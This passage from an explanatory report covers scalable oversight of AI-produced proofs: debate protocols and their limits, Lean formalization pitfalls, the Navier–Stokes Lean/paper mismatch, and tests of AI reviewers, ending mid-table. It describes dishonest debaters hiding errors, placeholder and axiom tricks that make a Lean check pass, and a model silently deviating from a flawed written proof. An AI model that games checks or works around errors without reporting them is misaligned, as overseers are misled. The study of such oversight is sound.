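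Argument length is a bigger problem when the reviewer lacks expertise. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Experts use concepts that keep their reasoning short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. Rewriting the reasoning for a layperson makes it much longer, and may change it so much that the expert is no longer good at spotting errors in it. A model that has learned its own shortcuts could have the same difficulty.

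Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be short enough to search or able to stay correct despite a few flaws. Researchers have since developed protocols based on each option.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the argument short enough for a critic to search. The debater making the argument writes out every step in a form the judge could check. The critic reads the whole argument and names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

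*Doubly efficient* means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their part with little work. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T. The judge makes the same number of judgments however large T is. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

This avoids obfuscation because no part of the argument remains to be unpacked. A critic who can judge every step correctly goes through the list. But the method works only for arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. In the programming example, the author would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works. The method also assumes that the models can predict very accurately what the judge would say about each step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit may overestimate the models.

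A model can easily go through a 200-step argument. But a step written for specialists may turn into hundreds of steps when someone rewrites it for a layperson. If each of the 200 steps becomes 1,000 smaller ones, the critic has 200,000 to check.

#### When judges are uncertain

People often disagree about a step, so a second version of the protocol treats each judgment as a probability. In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

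The number of ratings now grows in proportion to K², where K is the largest factor by which the final answer can magnify a small change in the raters' probabilities.

If a conclusion needs all 200 steps to hold, K is about 200. For example, if each step's chance of approval drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass drops to about 82%, a drop about 180 times as large. With K at about 200, K² is about 40,000, far more than the number of steps. The protocol saves judgments only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 14 here.

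A constant number of judgments may also be large. With the constants in the protocol as written, a single disputed step would need about 20 million ratings even if K were 1. A more careful analysis could probably reduce this greatly, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

### Letting the critic be unsure

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is meant for arguments that still hold despite some errors. It goes back to following one path, but the critic no longer has to find the false sub-claim.

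One model, the *prover*, splits the main claim into sub-claims. Another, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two models then repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide. The prover gains points for naming the right direction, and more points the further off the estimate was.

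Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more sub-claims at the next level, the estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding an error, whereas in the older kind of debate it could win outright by doing so.

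A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each estimate is off by only 10 points, so the prover gains little by disputing any one of them, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

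To rule this out, the prover's argument has to be *stable*. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. In the example, ε is 0.1 and the main claim is wrong with probability 1, so ρ must be at least 10. A low ρ means that small doubts about many sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

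An earlier preprint contained the kind of hard-to-find error that the paper is about. It defined stability slightly differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and later became co-authors.

The corrected theorem has one part for each side:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it knows the answer to every sub-claim and its decomposition is stable.
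- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low, even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few sub-claims.

Good arguments must therefore be stable to be accepted. Without stability, bad arguments lose, but so do correct arguments that have no stable form.

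The restriction to a few sub-claims matters because, in the theorem, the estimator's work grows roughly as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee also concerns average scores over many questions, so it describes what the two models should learn if developers train them under these rules. The administrator could still get a wrong verdict on a particular proof.

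### How sensitivity sets the number of checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, with a guarantee for each individual question. Both sides first agree on how sub-claims combine, for example by majority or by requiring all of them. The author then splits the main claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. If the critic shows that the main claim depends too delicately on the sub-claims, the author loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that the protocol prescribes, and the debate continues on that one. The judge decides the last claim.

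The critic never has to know which sub-claim is false. It only has to understand how they fit together.

The measure of delicacy is *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the main claim if the author's stated answers to all of them were reversed. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight. Li and colleagues show that this equals the ρ in the stability condition.

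The critic also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the author's main claim is false, the sub-claims that the author got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the main claim. That block has a total weight of at least 1, so the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of the errors.

#### A majority and a chain

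Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. The author says that two-thirds of them do. For the claim to be false, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be among those that the author has wrongly counted as support. A random choice from the two-thirds therefore finds one with probability at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4,

so the sensitivity is 4. With 99 papers, the author would be counting on 66. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong. That gives a chance of 17/66, or about 26%.

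If the author instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake overturns the majority. Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

In a proof, every step normally has to hold. If the author says that all q steps are true, each step alone is a sensitive block, because one false step breaks the argument. Each step therefore needs a weight of at least 1. Giving every step a weight of exactly 1 is enough, so the smallest possible total weight, which is the sensitivity, is q. One random check finds a single false step with probability 1/q.

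These chances multiply across the levels of a debate. With d levels, each run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table assumes three levels, with each claim split into 99 sub-claims, which makes 99³ = 970,299 final claims.

| How the sub-claims combine | Sensitivity at each level | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
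|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two-thirds said to be true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 said to be true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the first row, the debaters can ignore nearly all of the argument. In the last row, random checking would take them more effort than reading all 970,299 final claims.

Dividing a chain differently doesn't help. The administrator's proof has a sensitivity of 200 if all its steps are at one level. Splitting it in half repeatedly reduces the sensitivity to 2 at each level, but it takes eight levels, so the total sensitivity is 2⁸, or 256.

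#### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their protocol. It applies when every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all separate questions. To give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the main claim is true or false, a checker must then ask about at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of the final claims. For 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions in the first row of the table, about 873,000 in the last, and 180 for a single-level proof of 200 steps.

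If an argument is a chain of 200 steps and a checker looks at only 20 of them, there is some step that it looks at no more than 10% of the time. An error there will usually go unnoticed. The proof extends this to other ways of combining sub-claims. The limit holds even when the critic is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole structure of the argument.

But the theorem assumes that the checker can learn whether each final claim is true only by asking. Real critics read the steps, and some wrong steps look suspicious. This is how the critics described earlier could find most of the errors in competition proofs without searching at random. The lower bound therefore matters most for errors that look just like correct steps, which are also likely to remain after training on reviewers' approval.

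### Which kinds of redundancy help

A second proof of the same theorem only partly solves the problem. Independent lines of support make it less likely that honest mistakes leave a conclusion without a valid argument, but they do much less for sensitivity.

Suppose either of two separate 100-step lines of argument would be enough to prove a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, both lines must contain an error. Each may contain only one, so the critic might as well search a single line, where a random check succeeds 1 time in 100. This matches the definition, which gives a sensitivity of 100. Ten such lines would give the same sensitivity. In general, sensitivity equals the length of the shortest line, so an alternative proof helps the critic only if it is shorter.

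Sensitivity is low when overturning the conclusion requires errors in a substantial share of the sub-claims. If at least 5% of them must be wrong, weighting them equally shows that the sensitivity is at most 20, whether there are 100 sub-claims or 100,000. Evidence from many studies or repeated measurements can have this property, but an ordinary deduction doesn't, because one misapplied theorem can break it.

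Mathematical arguments can be rewritten to have this property. A theorem about *probabilistically checkable proofs* shows that anyone can rewrite a fully formal proof so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of detecting an error. In effect, the rewriting spreads any error over much of the text. But the rewriting requires an exact definition of a correct step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that such results fail when correctness depends on black-box judgments, such as a person's opinion of each step.

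#### Doing without an opponent

The same dividing line appears in systems with only one model. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* answers questions from a much weaker *verifier*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies interactive proofs because debate depends on assumptions that may not hold, such as that the two models are equally able and one of them is truthful.

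There is a proof that no debate system can efficiently verify every computation that relies on human judgment. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in two special cases.

The first is a computation that gives the same result even if a small share ε of the judgments are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of about 1/ε judgments, up to factors that depend on the version. Before learning which judgments the verifier will check, the prover must send a checksum, a short summary calculated from the full list of questions and answers, which makes the list hard to change afterward. A 200-step chain fails if even one step is false, so ε would have to be below 0.5% and the sample would be about as large as the proof.

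Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more tolerant of errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual careless mistakes, but it doesn't make a chain of steps tolerant. With three people judging each of 200 steps, two wrong answers out of 600 can still change the result if they concern the same step.

In the second case, the answers to all possible questions follow a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs only one direct query. A database can be put in this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a mathematician's judgment.

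### The judge's time and the debaters' time

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript to decide any problem that debate can settle efficiently. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads around 20 bits. This result at first seems to contradict the lower bound.

The method is much like the one in doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out the result of every operation in a long calculation, and the other points to an operation whose result is wrong. If there are s operations, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to identify the disputed one, plus three bits for its result and two inputs. The total is about 11 bits for 200 operations and about 23 for a million.

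The two results measure different people's work. The small number is how much the judge reads after the critic has pointed to the error. This result assumes that the critic has unlimited computing power and can always find the error, and the paper leaves open what happens with realistic debaters. Li and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of questions that the critic and the judge need together, including those that the critic must answer to find the error.

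Li and colleagues note that debaters could instead use doubly-efficient debate on the same tree of sub-claims. The judge would answer only one question, but the time needed would grow with the total number of final claims. For the three-level chain, the judge would look at one claim, but the debaters may have to go through 970,299.

Debate can save the administrator a great deal of human time on a long proof, but it doesn't save the models any work. At 200 steps, it makes sense to have the critic read all of them. The limit becomes serious when the argument is too long for the critic to read in full, or when the critic can't recognize the wrong step even after reading it. In the second case, the protocol of Li and colleagues still works, because its critic only picks claims at random and the judge decides the last one. But for a 200-step chain, the judge would have to decide nearly every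 step.

### When the last claim is technical too

The theorems also assume that once the debate has reached a small enough claim, the judge's answer is right, or at least right on average. A claim about the version number of a software library fits this assumption well, but the administrator has no way to decide a claim like "This theorem also applies to groups that are not linear", even though it is just as short.

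The harm from an administrator's mistakes depends on who picks the final claim. Suppose a proof is correct but the administrator would wrongly reject 4 of its 200 steps. If the administrator judges a step picked at random, they will reject the proof 2% of the time. If a dishonest critic who can predict the administrator's mistakes picks the step, they will reject it every time. A dishonest author can also get a false conclusion accepted by basing it on a claim that the administrator would wrongly accept.

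Choosing at random removes most of the critic's influence, but the judge's mistakes can then add up over repeated runs. In the majority example, the protocol may catch a false claim in only 1 of 64 runs, so the debaters run it 191 times. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, independently each time, an honest author has only about a 15% chance of getting through all 191 runs. Even if the administrator tolerates a few rejections, the judge's error rate has to be well below the rate at which the protocol catches real errors, which is difficult when that rate is 1 in 64 and unrealistic when it is 1 in 970,299.

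Having three people vote on each final claim would reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent. But laypeople who don't know a convention will probably all make the same mistake, so the improvement for technical claims could be close to zero.

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle judges whose answers vary at random, but leave open what happens when the judge is simply wrong about some questions. The prover-estimator paper also lists systematic human error as a problem that future protocols need to address.

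The debaters could break the technical claim into simpler ones. If explaining the claim takes a chain of 20 lay-level steps, the sensitivity of that part of the argument rises by a factor of 20. Barnes and Christiano also warn that the expert's real reason may be long experience with similar cases, which doesn't break down into steps.

It is often better to stop the debate there and ask a specialist to judge the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply proofs that a computer can check for mathematical claims, and reserving prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on less exact evidence.

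## Having a proof assistant check the logic

A proof assistant such as Lean can mechanically check the proof of a disputed mathematical claim, so no human has to settle the dispute if someone can write out the proof for it. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof in code. Lean expands the code into elementary inferences, and a small program called the *kernel* tests each one against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any inference breaks a rule.

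A proof assistant's kernel checks every step, so it doesn't become more likely to miss an error as the proof gets longer. A reviewer doesn't need to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it, because an invalid proof fails the check. A bug in the kernel could still make it accept an invalid proof, so developers keep the kernel small enough for others to inspect.

Bad writing doesn't prevent a proof assistant from checking a proof either. In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to obtain results about equations for frictionless fluids. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Buckmaster called the model-written proof "AI slop", but the pair verified it in Lean a week later.

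A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one, because either the mathematics or the code may be wrong. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers competition problems and proves its answers in Lean. When a proof fails, a language model decides whether to repair the code or redo the mathematics. In one problem, the system had derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, an error that no repair to the code could fix.

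### What a successful check leaves open

Lean can accept a file with gaps in its proofs. The keyword *sorry* makes Lean treat a claim as proved, with only a warning. An author can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, which could even be the theorem itself. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms.

Leang and colleagues use a program called SafeVerify to catch these tricks. It rejects proofs that contain placeholders, new axioms or a command that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. It also rejects a proof whose theorem differs from the one the system had accepted beforehand.

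A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem is about the right thing. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on fluid equations, has Lean proofs that use only the three standard axioms and have no unproved steps. But its Lean theorems concern sequences of numbers and functions of time. The fluid equations enter only through the theorems' hypotheses, some of which come from the literature. The paper discloses this, but an administrator who heard only that everything had compiled might think Lean had checked a result about fluids.

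### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The set {1, 2, −3} disproves the earlier made-up theorem that if no two members of a finite, nonempty set of nonzero integers add up to zero, the whole set doesn't either. But suppose someone translating the theorem into Lean writes ℕ (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of ℤ (the integers). Every member of the set is now positive, so their sum is positive too. Lean will accept a short, valid proof of this new theorem, without placeholders or extra axioms.

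Without knowing anything about the proof, the administrator could catch the mistake by asking whether the formal statement allows the set {1, 2, −3}.

Other mistakes come from definitions that only an experienced Lean user would question. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But the Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* is 0 in Lean. Lean therefore accepts a theorem about the fraction 1/(*n* + 1), which has no meaning in the original. It would also accept a proof that *n* equals 0, although 0 is the sum of 0 and 0 and so doesn't fit the definition.

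| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the proof compile without placeholders or extra axioms? | A program |
| Is the proved statement the one that everyone agreed on? | A program |
| Do the numbers, ranges and conditions match the original claim? | A careful non-expert with a plain-language translation |
| Does the statement cover the simple cases it should? | A non-expert, with help from someone who can read Lean |
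| Can anything satisfy all the hypotheses at once? | A non-expert can ask for an example, but a specialist may have to check it |
| Do the definitions mean what the field means by them? | A specialist who knows Lean |
| Does the code follow the argument in the written proof? | A specialist who can read both |

To confirm what Lean has proved, a specialist has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the proof, which can be very long. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The theorem is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and the administrator could compare that with the formal version with almost no help.

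### Using a model to compare the statements

In Leang and colleagues' system, Magenta, a language model called the *statement judge* makes this comparison. One model solves the problem, and another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer. The judge then compares the statement with the original problem and rejects it if a condition is missing, a number has changed or a new assumption makes the problem trivial. After a rejection, the system writes a new statement. It starts the proof only once the judge has accepted one.

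To measure how much the judge contributes, Leang and colleagues turned it off and used the first statement that was valid Lean code. They tested both versions on the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers.

| | Proofs that Lean accepted | Accepted proofs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the statement judge | 19 | 19 |
| Without the statement judge | 11 | 6 |

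Without the judge, five of the 11 accepted proofs (45.5%) supported a wrong answer. Since Lean had checked the logic, the formal statements in those cases must have differed from the problems. The judge also increased the number of successful proofs, probably because many distorted statements are impossible to prove and the system could not replace them without it.

The perfect score with the judge is encouraging, but it comes from only 19 proofs. Even if 15% of such proofs supported wrong answers, a sample of 19 would include none of those about 5% of the time. The test also counts only wrong answers, so it would miss a distorted statement that happened to include the right answer.

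Textbooks have been much harder. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote experienced Lean users who disputed the claim. One examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. These comments come from a discussion rather than a systematic audit, but they are a reason to be wary of relying on AI models to check faithfulness when the definitions are unfamiliar.

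Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their proof replaces the sum of two numbers in the earlier example with more complicated equations. Deciding whether the "smallest number" exists is then harder than the *halting problem*, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop. This worst-case result applies to human translators too, but it doesn't show how often ordinary papers contain such definitions. The Meta case is more useful evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

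### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean version of a proof that these equations can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time.

The official Millennium Prize problem consists of four statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI's result establishes C and D, which concern breakdown under a smooth force, in unlimited space and in space that repeats periodically. A and B, which concern fluids without an outside force, remain open.

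The Lean check was influential at first. Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen reported that the Lean code does not match the paper. Their simplest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that reverses a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of N⁻¹F in terms of the size of a smooth function F. Here ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value of F and its derivatives up to order *m*, and C for a constant that may depend on *m*:

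- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. F can be written as a sum of waves with two-dimensional frequencies *k*. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each extra derivative under control shrinks the bound on that wave by a similar factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and five leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite if the power is greater than 2, so the arithmetic works for both, but Lean has checked only the version with five.

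The other detailed example is equation (10.19), which helps show that two solutions of the constructed problem must be identical. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies. The paper uses a theorem from the literature, and the Lean code uses a different argument that needs only an easier case of that theorem. The model that wrote the Lean proof may have had good reason to do this, because a Lean proof can't simply cite a book.

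#### How the two versions came apart

A model that has to produce a working Lean proof can keep revising it until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't check whether the proof follows the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true, but a reader would be mistaken to conclude from the Lean check that the written proof is correct.

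A translator who follows a text closely can find errors in it, such as the condition that was too weak in the published proof mentioned earlier. But the administrator would need to know that the translator had reported such errors instead of quietly working around them.

Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't by itself show that it matches the original paper, because someone still has to compare the translation with both the code and the paper. A model can help find differences. When asked about the relevant part of the proof, GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, and the researchers document both against the code. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. The administrator can see that "*m* + 4" and "*m* + 5" differ, but needs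 a specialist to say whether the difference matters.

#### OpenAI's reply and the proof's present standing

OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, published after a mathematics meeting in London on 29 October, reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is consistent with how OpenAI describes its code repository, as a formalization of the *results* in the paper, which would be accurate even if the argument were different. But many readers would take that description to mean that the paper itself had been checked.

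Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. The theorem therefore has strong support if the formal versions of C and D are right, but the paper still needs ordinary review. In mid-October, experts were still working out the proof's method. ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, relaying Scientific American, reports growing signs that the proof does not follow the earlier approach people had associated with it.

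How much the mismatch matters depends on what the administrator is deciding. A foundation that gives a prize for proving the theorem could rely on the Lean version once a specialist has checked the formal statement. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative bound in another proof can't rely on Lean for it.

### What automatic formalization costs and where it works

Formal proofs used to take so much human work that few authors wrote them. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says the process was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI's researchers estimate that running the agents cost millions of dollars, but it's unclear how much of that went to formalization.

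Magenta better shows how much work small problems take. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, about 66% of the examination problems needed one attempt, and none needed more than six. A smaller specialized model succeeded on the first attempt for 42% of the problems, but needed about 120 attempts to cover all of them. Proving the statements took more work. With the open-weight prover, the successful run for a typical problem used about 300 internal model calls, and the hardest problems needed up to 3,000.

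Like the step labels that Lean produces, the reach of this method depends heavily on what Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains. A Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues said that Meta's system had proved exactly the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. The Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs show that models can now go well beyond short exercises when a large laboratory pays for it. An administrator with a 200-step proof in a field that Mathlib covers well could reasonably ask the author for a Lean version. In a new field, the author would first have to formalize basic concepts, each of which adds a definition for the specialist to check.

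Formalizing the mathematics also doesn't make it understandable. Magenta, paired with a small open-weight model, produced accepted Lean proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Leang and colleagues still found gaps between the written explanations and the formal proofs, so they added another model to compare the two.

### Claims that Lean cannot check

Lean can check a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations break down, but the proof wouldn't change how water flows through a pipe. The equations treat a fluid as one continuous substance, although it consists of separate particles. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that a breakdown would mean this assumption can fail. Engineers have to use experiments to judge whether the equations are accurate enough for a particular aircraft wing.

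Proof assistants have the same limit in empirical research. If a model writes a paper on a drug trial, Lean could check that a formula for the margin of error follows from stated assumptions. It can't check whether the patients took the drug, whether someone recorded the results correctly or whether the assumptions fit the trial. In a software audit, a formal proof can show that a program meets its written specification, even if the specification leaves out the attack users should worry about.

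A Lean check also can't show whether a proved theorem answers the question people care about. Many mathematicians are more interested in fluids without an outside force, which OpenAI's result doesn't cover. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's later Yang–Mills claim, arguing that the official problem specifically excludes the kind of existence result the company proved.

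Even a correct answer to the right question may not be worth much. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes the Navier–Stokes problem as "important but useless". Mathematicians had hoped that solving it would give them new tools for studying turbulence, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

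## Measuring how reliable a review procedure is

Suppose the administrator has settled on a procedure that combines a step checker, a search for errors and a short debate over disputed points. The foundation's trustees ask how often the procedure accepts invalid proofs. The administrator can count the accepted proofs but not how many of them are invalid, because that would require a correct verdict on each one. Waiting doesn't help much, since an error in an accepted proof may go unnoticed for years.

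Researchers test review procedures on work they already know to be correct or flawed. Some use questions whose answers experts can grade, some insert errors into existing papers, and some collect solutions in which experts have identified the flaws. Each method measures the procedure's accuracy on the test material, but someone still has to argue that it would be similarly accurate on the proofs that reviewers lack the expertise to check.

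### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers pick a task that a model does better than non-experts but that experts can still grade. The non-experts supervise the model using an oversight method, and the experts then judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. If non-experts judge 50% of proofs correctly without the method and 62% with it, while experts judge 90% correctly, the method narrows the gap from 40 points to 28.

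*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test. Participants answered exam questions from many academic subjects, and questions about long passages that they had little time to read. They could chat with an unreliable language model, and with its help they did substantially better than either they or the model did alone.

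A person using a model can outscore both the model and the person working alone, without judging anything the model says. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model is right 75% of the time on both the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. If they answer the questions they know and copy the model on the others, they score 82.5%. This works only if the person knows things that the model doesn't.

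Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of this strategy. Participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive.

They then ran their own test with 192 people and questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person answered four two-option questions, and GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward. They would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

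The overall score doesn't show how rarely people caught the model's mistakes. They ended with the right answer in only 72 of the 192 conversations about questions the model had got wrong, and in 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both options made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

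As with debate, the review procedure needs to do better than simply accepting the model's answer. The administrator should also look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

#### From questions experts can mark to ones they can't

The proofs the administrator wants to know about, which no available expert can mark, differ from test questions in more than difficulty. A question with an agreed answer usually belongs to a settled part of its field, so the model has probably seen related material in training and a non-expert can look up the background. A good sandwiching result in settled mathematics may therefore overestimate how reliable the review procedure is on new mathematics.

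Researchers can run the test at several levels of difficulty to see whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises. They can also use recent proofs that specialists have only just settled, and hide the verdicts from the judges. But this sample leaves out proofs that specialists gave up on.

Sometimes experts can mark part of a question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from *complementary labels*, which rule out one answer without giving the right one. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. If there are K possible answers and each wrong one is equally likely to be the one ruled out, then

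accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × *m*,

where *m* is the share of cases in which the system chose the answer that an expert ruled out. With four possible diagnoses and an *m* of 10%, the system is right about 70% of the time. This doesn't help with a verdict on a proof, which has only two possible values. Ruling out "valid" is the same as knowing that the proof is invalid.

### Planting errors in papers

A tester can add a mistake to an existing paper instead of finding work that experts can mark. The tester then knows at least one thing that a good review should report.

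An early test, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), gave GPT-4 short computer science papers with inserted errors. GPT-4 found the errors in 7 of 13 papers, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Human reviewers can do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If many of those reviews covered the same paper, the experiment tested only a few flaws.

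In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, the same kind of fault as a proof that leaves out a case. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors might have reported only the results that suited them.

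These scores depend on how subtle the tester makes the errors. The models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made harder ones. The administrator therefore can't infer from the 71% what share of errors GPT-5.5 would catch elsewhere. The number is more useful for comparing systems on the same papers, though Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from a difference of a few errors.

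He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, but nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

#### False alarms on untouched copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in copies of 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 recent machine learning preprints. They gave each reviewing system the faulty copies and an unaltered copy of every paper. The table shows the share of planted errors caught by Skepthical, a system they built from several models and checking tools, and by GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions.

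| Kind of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
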